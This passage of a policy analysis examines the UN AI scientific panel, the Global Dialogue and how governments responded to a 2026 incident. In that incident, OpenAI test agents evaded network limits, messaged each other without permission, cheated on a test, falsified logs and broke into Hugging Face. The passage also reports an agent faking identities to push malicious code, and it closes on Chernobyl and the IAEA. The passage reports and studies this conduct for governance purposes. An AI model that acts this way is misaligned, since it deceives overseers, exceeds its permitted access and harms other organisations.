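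The common set of facts also has value, but less of it was new than the launch suggested. The panel drew the evidence dilemma and several of its points about risk from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose lead author is also Bengio. The panel's more distinctive contribution is that experts from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel put their names to the same findings. Ressa said that national differences had not been the hardest part of writing the report. She hoped that it would bring governments back to "the same reality", which would be a political gain as much as a scientific one.

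Ayalew and his co-authors make the most specific argument about access. They consider access to technology, together with the ability to set conditions on it, the theme that could deliver commitments, because it came up repeatedly and fits the UN's long-standing work on development. They think human rights cannot be the basis for the Dialogue because governments are too divided over them. They also rule out general principles of governance, because many delegations wanted some coordination but offered few ideas about which forum should keep AI development from endangering peace or security.

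They are probably right about the relative odds. Governments ranked capacity-building first before the meeting, the co-chairs found agreement on it afterwards, and Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI. But the countries that most want access to AI can provide little of it themselves. The panel estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. Tanner and colleagues record that when Washington held back Fable 5, many of the countries that had joined its new supply-chain partnership wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. A commitment made in Geneva could not have reassured them, because the decision belonged to the US government. Participants in the same expert meeting suggested that China has helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomatic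 promises.

A better argument for the ordinary work is that much of it concerns harms that no shock will put on the agenda. The panel describes translation software that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Mistakes like this can kill patients one at a time, in different clinics, without ever becoming an event that draws policymakers' attention. AI's weaker performance in most of the world's languages and the slow loss of trust in what people see online also do harm without such an event. If the panel helps with these problems at all, it will do so through its regular reports.

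This weakens the fourth premise but does not refute it. The value of the ordinary work, *W*, includes benefits that a crisis upgrade could not replace. *W* is probably still modest after one overlapping report and one meeting that produced no commitments, so the possibility of an upgrade does not need to be worth much to exceed it.

### What would carry over into a crisis

The panel's work gathering evidence would carry over best to a crisis. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos could find serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. The panel's July report included a detailed account of the episode, so the panel can cover a recent event within about three months alongside its other work. But it drew most of the facts from Anthropic and from Mozilla, whose engineers had used the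 model to fix hundreds of flaws in the Firefox browser. Both had a success to publicise. A developer whose system had caused an accident would have much less reason to be open, and the panel cannot compel it to share information.

The agreed text could also help after a shock, when governments may dispute even the basics, as they did over COVID-19. It would show that experts from rival countries had already agreed, when they had no particular incident to defend or exploit, that reliable ways of controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. No government has to accept that finding, but dismissing it as the other side's invention would be awkward.

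In a crisis, the Dialogue's wide attendance would help more with winning votes than with responding quickly. A proposal to strengthen the panel would need a majority in the General Assembly, and many of the governments it would rely on have now seen a presentation of the panel's work. But the Dialogue does not meet again until 3 May 2027, ten months after Geneva, and that meeting must also prepare for the review of the Global Digital Compact. The Dialogue also did not create a high-level channel to Washington, which would be the most important one if the failing system were American.

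Capacity-building works too slowly to help in the first weeks of an emergency. Over several years it could matter a great deal, because a government with its own testing staff would not have to trust a developer's or the panel's account of what had gone wrong. During a crisis, though, governments' demand for access might hinder the response. The natural response to a dangerous model is to restrict it, as the United States briefly did with Mythos and Fable 5, but most governments came to Geneva wanting wider access to the technology. If someone then asked them to turn the panel or the Dialogue into a means of controlling it, many would ask what they would get in return.

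## The panel's assessment of the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, fifteen days after the panel published its Preliminary Report, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the intruders were its own agents, which it had been testing on cybersecurity tasks.

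*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026), the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, brought an account of the incident to governments through the UN. Between May and July, OpenAI's agents got around limits on their network access, exchanged messages when they should have worked separately, cheated on a test and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps.

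### Evidence in instalments

OpenAI had signs of trouble long before the public did. The company acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages and that agents had reached the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating, and OpenAI resumed the tests. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, and the next day the company connected them to the breach at Hugging Face.

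When the panel warned on 1 July that agents do not reliably follow instructions, OpenAI's agents had already been evading restrictions for weeks. The United Nations describes the panel as a global early-warning system, but the panel may only assess existing research, so it can warn only of what somebody has already published. In this case, OpenAI itself had not yet understood what was happening.

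OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and the two companies then released more details in stages. On 27 July, Hugging Face published a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions the agents took over four and a half days (Institute for Security and Technology, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, 2026). OpenAI added on 5 August that its agents had been cooperating since May, and published its full technical report on 26 August.

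In the August account, OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour to four patterns: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting with apparently impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Many agents had already found the answers by cheating. They went on to break into Hugging Face's systems because they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had got those answers, so the break-in did not raise their scores. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed the training of its most advanced models.

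### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out the investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it.

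The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the exchange and about 700 in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined in anyway. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7 per cent of the records that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

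METR disclosed several limits on its investigation. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine. The earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the affair were out of scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, apart from cuts marked in the text, the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. There was so much material that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

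The most revealing limit appears in a footnote, where the investigators write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators who depend on being invited back have a reason to be tactful that inspectors with a legal right of entry do not. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR called on AI companies soon after the disclosure to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers.

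### The brief of 21 September

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief 62 days after OpenAI's disclosure and 26 days after the two August reports. The resolution's clause on thematic briefs made this possible because the panel could use it without getting a government's permission or declaring an emergency. The panel had announced thematic briefs as part of its regular output when it launched the Preliminary Report, so it only had to put the incident ahead of the subjects it had planned.

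The members based their assessment on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research on AI agents. They could not demand further evidence, including the records METR had read. Their account of the breach is fairly well supported, because Hugging Face, the victim, had its own records and METR had studied the agents' messages. The evidence about May and June, and about the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems in mid-July, came mostly from OpenAI and the advisers it had chosen. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

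The brief is mainly about how people could lose control of AI. In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the term for cases where people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio named three conditions that researchers have long thought could lead there:

1. a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what people intended;
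2. the capability to pursue it;
3. an environment that allows it.

He said that all three had come together that summer in a real system outside the laboratory. According to the published evidence, the goal was to get a passing score by any means, the capability included finding unreported security flaws, and the environment was a series of tests with reduced safeguards.

Training can produce such a goal without anyone intending it. The panel discusses reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not want, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the scoring itself. If training rewards a successful cheat, the system becomes more likely to cheat again. OpenAI found something similar when it reviewed a training run that had helped produce the model mainly responsible for the incident. Complicated forms of cheating had become more common during the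 run, and training had reinforced them.

By the panel's definition, the incident was at most a partial loss of control. OpenAI began stopping the test runs after an alert drew its attention, and nobody in charge had tried to stop them before that. The members were more concerned about future incidents. They argue that stopping the agents in this one does not prove that people could stop more capable agents, which may be better at finding loopholes and hiding their activity. They declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but they refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. Their position is reasonable given how little data they have, but a finance minister can't use it to decide how much to spend on the problem.

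The panel's most relevant point for international institutions is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Other cases that summer support this. After Hugging Face's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems, the earliest in April. On 4 August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported 17 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during its own tests. In the most serious case, an agent created fake online identities to press a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that each organisation disclosed its incidents in different detail. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. The panel's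 point is in effect an argument for sharing incident reports, which the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed in 2024 but the General Assembly left out of the resolution.

The members did not recommend that or anything else, because they are not allowed to prescribe policy. Instead, they offered options drawn from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, where people manage dangerous systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. Qinghua Lu, a panel member who specialises in AI engineering, came close to a recommendation when she said in the press release that "we need to" adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones, though she did not say who should do it. The panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. At the UN, that phrase brings to mind the Security Council, which met on AI two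 days later.

Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reports that the brief came out in an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders could have it when they gathered in New York for the Assembly's High-level Week. The haste shows in the press release, which prints nearly the same sentence of Lu's twice in a row. A government that disliked the findings could dismiss them as a draft. However, the panel has promised to post updated versions and keep the earlier ones listed, so readers will be able to see what changes. The panel probably chose well, because waiting for a polished text would have meant missing a week when many heads of government were in the same city.

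### Misalignment or corporate misconduct

Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) that the panel had misread the incident. They do not oppose the UN's work on AI, and Virginia Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed the panel.

Tucker and his co-authors object to the panel's choice of case. They think it presented a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct as a new class of risk. In their view, the system did exactly what OpenAI had built it to do. The company gave its agents a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical route. They argue that the panel moves the blame from the company to the software when it writes that agents cheated or made sacrifices for the group. They would rather make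 companies liable for their conduct. They argue that liability is already enough reason to act and does not depend on a disputed theory about AI catastrophe.

The panel had anticipated some of this in a note in the brief, which says that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour results from "deliberate corporate choices" about training, evaluation and deployment. Salvaggio had found that kind of statement lacking in the Preliminary Report's definition of AI. Tucker and colleagues reply that the members do not follow their own note elsewhere, for instance when they write that agents "willingly" risked their reward to benefit the group. The panel also describes liability as an established way to make those responsible for unsafe activity bear some of its costs, but sees difficulties in proving what caused the harm, defining reasonable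 care and covering losses too large for one firm.

The critics are right that much of the failure was ordinary. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards, and the managers who needed to know what one team saw in May were not told. The panel says the immediate lesson is the neglect of basic cybersecurity. The Institute for Security and Technology found the same weaknesses in all the cases it examined that summer: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. A regulator could act on those facts without a theory of misalignment.

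The claim that the system did exactly what OpenAI had built it to do is harder to accept. The company had meant most of these agents to work in isolation, and several agents noted that their actions were outside their task. The critics warn against reading such notes as evidence of a mind, since a model produces whatever text is plausible given its training and the input. That caution is fair, but about 700 agents attacked another company, whatever their notes meant. Security failures explain how the agents were able to do this but do not fully explain why they kept trying.

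The panel's explanation could also support the remedy the critics want. Courts deciding whether a developer took reasonable care often consider what the developer could have foreseen. Now that a UN panel has described agents that cooperate without permission and conceal their actions, future developers will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen such behavior. The panel also had good reason to choose this incident, because it cannot investigate for itself and few incidents come with accounts from the developer, the victim and an outside investigator.

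### Who pays for the panel

Other criticism concerned the panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, had pointed out in July that the panel named its donors but not the amounts they gave or any conditions they set. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but nobody had published their declarations. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of individual experts' declarations, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this was evidence that donors had captured the panel. They also noted that the panel warns about developers testing their own models but relies heavily on developers' evidence. That criticism applies even more strongly to a brief about one developer's accident.

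Four days after the brief appeared, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an article in the British news outlet Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. At least one donor's link to a developer was already public. The Omidyar Network, whose fund helped pay for the Preliminary Report, announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a Guardian disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American outlet.

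Signs of such ties are hard to find in the brief. The panel described serious failures at OpenAI and blamed training methods in current use, which is unflattering to Anthropic too. This will not reassure Tucker and his co-authors, who think stories about startling machine behaviour help advertise the developers' models. If they are right, even an alarming brief could suit an investor. Readers cannot settle the matter while the declarations and the terms of the donations remain private. The UN's usual assurance that it neither directs the panel's work nor approves its findings does not address this concern, which is about donors.

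The difficulty began with the resolution, which gave the panel no new money. According to a UN transcript, a South African reporter asked Guterres how a UN that was running out of funds could support the panel, and he answered that he had no doubt about finding funding for a purpose of global interest. In a larger crisis, the panel would need more money quickly, just when its donors' investments would attract the most suspicion.

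### A crisis function without an upgrade

The panel gave world leaders an assessment of a serious incident within about two months. It needed no new powers to perform this crisis function, because a clause that governments had agreed in calmer times was enough.

The panel's assessment was limited to explaining what the facts might mean, after the companies and METR had established them. The brief came 62 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the main evidence was not public for the first 36 of those days. A larger staff might have shortened the remaining 26 days, but only earlier access to the records could have shortened the first 36.

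Governments would have had an account of the incident even without the panel. The Institute for Security and Technology published its analysis 46 days before the brief and placed the summer's incidents at Level 2 on a warning scale from 0 to 5. The panel's particular contribution was its standing, because the Assembly had appointed its members and their assessment did not come from an American company or think tank. That standing probably matters most to governments without their own experts. But the panel would have had far less to say without METR's investigation, which did not depend on the panel.

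The circumstances were also unusually favourable. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it. OpenAI admitted its part a day after making the connection, then let outsiders read its records. Nobody died. No army was involved, so nobody could easily invoke the military limit to keep the panel out. A developer facing lawsuits over deaths, or a government that regarded the system as a state secret, would be unlikely to be as open.

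The brief is evidence both for and against the fourth premise. It adds to *W*, the value of what the panel does with its existing powers, and so raises the standard a possible upgrade must meet. Governments might also decide that a panel that can produce such a brief without new powers does not need any. But the incident makes clearer what a useful upgrade would include. The panel could already choose its subject, write quickly and publish without permission, but it could not obtain evidence that a company preferred to withhold. If the next developer is less open than OpenAI was, the right to publish a brief will be much less useful.

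## Where governments turned after the incident

Hugging Face announced the break-in nine days after the first Dialogue closed in Geneva, and the next Dialogue was almost ten months away. A government that wanted to take the matter up at the UN had to use another forum. France chose the Security Council, the fifteen-member body responsible for international peace and security, where Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States each hold a veto. Other responses followed in Washington, Paris and Bridgetown over the next two months. Together, these responses are the first real evidence on the second premise, that willing governments turn first to existing bodies.

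### The Security Council on 23 September

The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members, and the country that holds it can call meetings on subjects it cares about. France held it in September and convened ministers on the 23rd, when heads of government were in New York for the General Assembly. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting.

The Council had discussed AI before. South Korea convened an open debate in September 2025, according to a UN transcript, and the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a joint statement that Slovenia issued on 31 December 2025 with support from France, Denmark and Greece. But this was the first Council meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including the danger that people lose control of them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From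 the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge of hacking, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Nobody had misused OpenAI's agents, but the argument about misuse tied the subject to the Council's mandate in a way that agents cheating on a test would not have.

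Bengio spoke first, followed by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face then spoke by video. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) had reported this order the day before. The Council thus heard in one sitting from both the developer of the agents and the company they had attacked.

Bengio told ambassadors that the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. He rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice but to race, and called for governments to license the most advanced systems. He also wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according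 to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

The executives' requests overlapped with his. Altman asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of advanced systems, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn one another of new vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed a system of evaluation and verification so that states could check one another's commitments, and common tests backed by notification of any incident that matters for global security. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what their agents did. He also warned the Council against science-fiction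 imagery, and thought the greater danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI.

All four therefore wanted some international way to report incidents. In the published accounts of the meeting, none of them suggested that the Dialogue take on incident sharing, which the General Assembly had left out of its mandate. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, did point to the panel and the Global Digital Compact, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

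Bengio, the panel's co-chair, was in an awkward position. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, yet he was now asking for licences and treaties, presumably speaking for himself. An ambassador from a country such as India, which had insisted in June on strict adherence to the panel's terms, could fairly have wondered which of his statements were the panel's findings and which were his own opinions.

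### How the United States and China answered

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. He also said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, Shang and Tan reported for Xinhua in the Chinese-language *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

Nothing Kratsios said in September went beyond the American position before the incident. A year earlier, in the same chamber, he had said that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In June 2026, weeks before the incident, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, presented the Washington statement on AI opportunity as an alternative to global governance,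 as IANS reported in *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Helberg also saw possible benefits in working with other countries on particular security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). So the United States was already open to cooperation on specific dangers, provided that no international body ran it.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the opposite side. He warned against powerful states using AI to pursue "digital hegemony" and called the technology a shared asset for all humanity. He also wanted more open-source cooperation and public oversight of technology companies. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, a more cautious position than support. Beijing risks little by taking this position while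 Washington is certain to object. Nobody tested how China would respond to a proposal for UN inspectors in its own laboratories.

The other permanent members were split as well. Barrot urged governments to write common rules within the UN framework and create a global mechanism for governing AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Miliband, wanted companies to be more transparent and governments to be better prepared for AI accidents. Russia's deputy ambassador accepted the need for human control of AI but said that each state should decide on its own controls, and that any dialogue should be between governments and by consensus. Given that position, a Russian veto would be about as likely as an American one.

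Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, came closest to the idea of preparing institutions before a disaster. He argued that the Council could not wait for a total collapse before putting collective defences together. But he wanted the Council to do the preparing, and he did not mention the panel or the Dialogue in his reported remarks. The meeting was a briefing, where members make statements but need not adopt anything, and there is no report that they did.

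### Two agreements in Washington

On the day the Council met, China's president, Xi Jinping, began a three-day state visit to Washington. Economic officials from the two countries had already discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. On 25 September the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments' announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

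The US and China agreed to set up an AI safety channel only 66 days after OpenAI's disclosure. No other arrangement that autumn included both of the governments whose companies build most of the leading models, and these two would have the most information to share if an American or Chinese system failed badly. Still, the agreement was a small step. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found the Chinese statement light on details and the summit short of major breakthroughs, though some experts valued working groups that might keep problems from escalating. Two days earlier, Bengio had asked the Council for a common definition of an AI incident. Until Washington and Beijing agree on one, each will decide for itself which events warrant contacting the other.

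Trump did not sound committed to it. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he told reporters on 29 September, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). That day he signed a second agreement, this time with the heads of AI companies: Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk.

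The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to test them, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. All of these commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it, and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signers left open the possibility that governments might later write the steps into law. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. One critic they interviewed, Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risk.

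Pressure from the companies themselves may also have influenced the president. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (2026) reports that earlier that month Amodei had called for leading firms to slow down, and Altman and Musk had wanted safety measures to catch up. Huang and Zuckerberg played the danger down. Because the executives disagreed, any accord they could all sign was bound to be mild.

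The promise of an outside auditor matters most for the panel. Auditors the companies choose may get access to some of the private evidence that the panel lacks, but they will report to the companies' boards. Governments outside the United States will learn what the auditors found only if someone decides to tell them.

### Paris and Bridgetown

On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed French president Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

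Google and Meta had signed Trump's accord six weeks earlier, so they were willing to promise outside checks to at least one government. They may have seen more reason to please the government that regulates them than one that mostly does not. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both. The shared alerts, which cover ten companies and six governments, are also the closest anyone came that autumn to what the four briefers had asked of the Council.

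Two weeks later, Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in its capital, Bridgetown. At its close on 23 November, Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He said countries needed independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that they could learn from one another. He also wanted the framework to include countries from all over the world (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

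The summit's formal result, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, had a different emphasis. In it, participants urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. They also proposed regional pools of the processors that AI systems run on, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that participants had also asked for support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control, but only the call for investment was addressed to potential funders. The first Dialogue had ended in much the same way. Many governments seem to regard access to AI as part of safety, or as a condition for cooperating on it.

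The next day Guterres addressed a Security Council debate on technology and conflict. He said the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives them all the same evidence. "We must use them to build effective cooperation," he said, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said this meant agreeing on common baselines for the most advanced systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He also called again for a multilateral framework with independent oversight.

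That is the clearest statement by a senior official that the two bodies should be at the centre of the response. It is less clear whether Guterres wanted them strengthened. Both could help governments agree on baselines and methods without new powers, but neither could provide independent oversight under its present terms. His reported words could mean that the panel should take on oversight, in which case it would have to be greatly strengthened, or that a new institution should do it, which would leave the panel roughly as it is.

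Much of his speech also concerned matters outside the two bodies' mandates. He told ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future" (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026) and warned against connecting AI to the command of nuclear weapons. The Council can discuss civilian and military AI together, which is one practical reason for a worried government to prefer it.

The end of Guterres's term on 31 December 2026 also weakens his deadline, because a successor will have to press governments to meet it. The timing otherwise suits the two bodies, since the second Dialogue and the start of the Assembly session that reviews the Global Digital Compact both fall within the year.

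### The rest of the field

Several other forums were available, and each has something that the two UN bodies lack.

Britain hosted the first in a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have since hosted one each. Heads of government attend, and companies have used the meetings to announce safety commitments. But the summits' declarations are not binding, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the 2025 Paris declaration. The summits also have no permanent staff to call on between meetings.

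The International AI Safety Report came out of the first summit, and in 2025 its writers began publishing short updates between the yearly editions, much like the panel's thematic briefs. They could have assessed the OpenAI incident in one of these updates but, unlike the panel's members, they were not appointed by the General Assembly.

Nine countries and the European Union founded a network of national AI safety and security institutes in November 2024. Some of the institutes see companies' models before release, so they can obtain evidence that the panel has to wait for. China was not among the founders. Conversely, American developers would have little reason to report an accident to China's new World AI Cooperation Organization.

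With so many forums, none was the obvious place to go, so the choice fell to whoever was willing to convene a meeting. France used its month in the Council's presidency and later its own capital, Trump used the White House, and Mottley used Bridgetown. No government has that kind of control over the panel or the Dialogue. This protects both bodies from capture by any one state, but it also means that no leader can quickly put them to work on their own, or take much credit for doing so.

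### Nobody asked for an upgrade

In the published accounts of these meetings, no government proposed new powers or money for the panel or the Dialogue, and there is no sign that the General Assembly had approved either by early December. Barrot's global mechanism and Guterres's framework were the closest proposals, but neither man is reported to have said that his should develop from the two existing bodies. The Assembly normally settles the UN's budget for the coming year in the last days of December, so it could still add a few posts, though by then this would hardly count as a response to a crisis.

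The lack of a proposal is more revealing than a defeat would have been. American opposition could have defeated an upgrade, but it does not explain why nobody proposed one, since the February vote on the panel's members had already shown that the Assembly can act over an American objection. A group of friendly governments could have drafted a one-page resolution asking the panel to collect incident reports that companies and states chose to submit. This would have required little, and all four of the Council's briefers had just asked for something like it.

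### A small shock or a missed chance

One explanation is that the incident was too small to create an opportunity for new policy. Nobody died, the facts came out gradually, and new cases kept emerging separately, so policymakers never faced a single undeniable event. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, and The News International reported that his government had learned of it only months afterwards. American policy also looked much the same at the end of September as it had in June. Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and, according to Gold (2026) in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

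AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the Assembly's General Debate in 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The count would have risen steeply even without the incident, because the 2022 debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A comparison with 2025 would better show the incident's effect.

The other explanation is that the incident did create an opportunity for new agreements, and governments used it without the two UN bodies. The evidence for this is that a president who says he wanted to do nothing agreed within five days to an incident channel with his country's main rival and an accord with its largest AI companies. The channel goes further than the cooperation with allies that Helberg had in mind in June. OpenAI's incident was probably not the only cause, since the trade talks were advancing anyway and executives were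 lobbying for action, but it is hard to believe that either agreement would have taken the same form without it.

The evidence best fits a narrow window, in which governments were ready for measures that needed few signatures, cost little and bound nobody. The two UN bodies are badly suited to producing such measures quickly. Whether governments bypassed them depends on the measure. A panel of forty academics and executives could not have provided a confidential line between Washington and Beijing, so the creation of that line is little evidence against the UN bodies. The Dialogue was an obvious home for shared incident alerts, but France, which had asked in September for rules within the UN framework, joined five other countries in putting them in the Paris Call instead. Because France supports the UN's role, its choice is stronger evidence of a bypass than the same choice by a government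 that rejects that role.

What France and others did can be read more charitably. The review of the Compact was less than a year away, and supporters of the two bodies may have preferred not to reopen the terms early and risk losing what they had. Nobody seems to have had a draft ready either, which in Kingdon's scheme is the usual reason a policy window closes unused. Both points suggest that the result might differ next time, but they don't show that governments turned to the panel or the Dialogue this time.

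The events of 2026 therefore give the second premise mixed support. Governments went to an existing body, the Security Council, to discuss the incident, and they drew on the panel by having its co-chair speak first. But they set up something new each time they made promises, and those arrangements will also be in place when the next shock comes. The case for the two UN bodies relies on officials starting with whatever already exists. If that habit holds, it may lead them instead to the channel between Washington and Beijing, or to the companies' auditors.

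## Chernobyl and the International Atomic Energy Agency

In 1986, five months after a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine, governments adopted two treaties that gave new tasks to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Nobody proposed doing the same for the panel or the Dialogue in 2026. Chernobyl is the clearest case of an existing institution growing quickly after a shock. But the IAEA was already much stronger than the two UN bodies, and it gained less power than the speed of the treaties suggests.

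### An agency without safety inspectors

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to check that civilian nuclear material did not end up in weapons. Once China joined in January 1984, every state with significant nuclear activities was a member. The agency had a permanent secretariat in Vienna, a Board of Governors that met several times a year, and a General Conference of all its members.

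The agency had much less authority over safety. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* recounts that the founders expected it to impose safety standards on the projects it assisted and to send inspectors to check them. But it never formally appointed any safety inspectors, and in 1976 the Board replaced routine inspections with advisory visits that needed the host government's consent. The agency's safety codes for power plants were only recommendations.

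Governments had an earlier chance to go further in March 1979, when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nobody was physically hurt and no significant radiation escaped, but Sigvard Eklund, the agency's director general, wanted international conventions on notifying other countries of an accident and helping one another afterwards. The Board turned him down because it thought guidelines would be enough.

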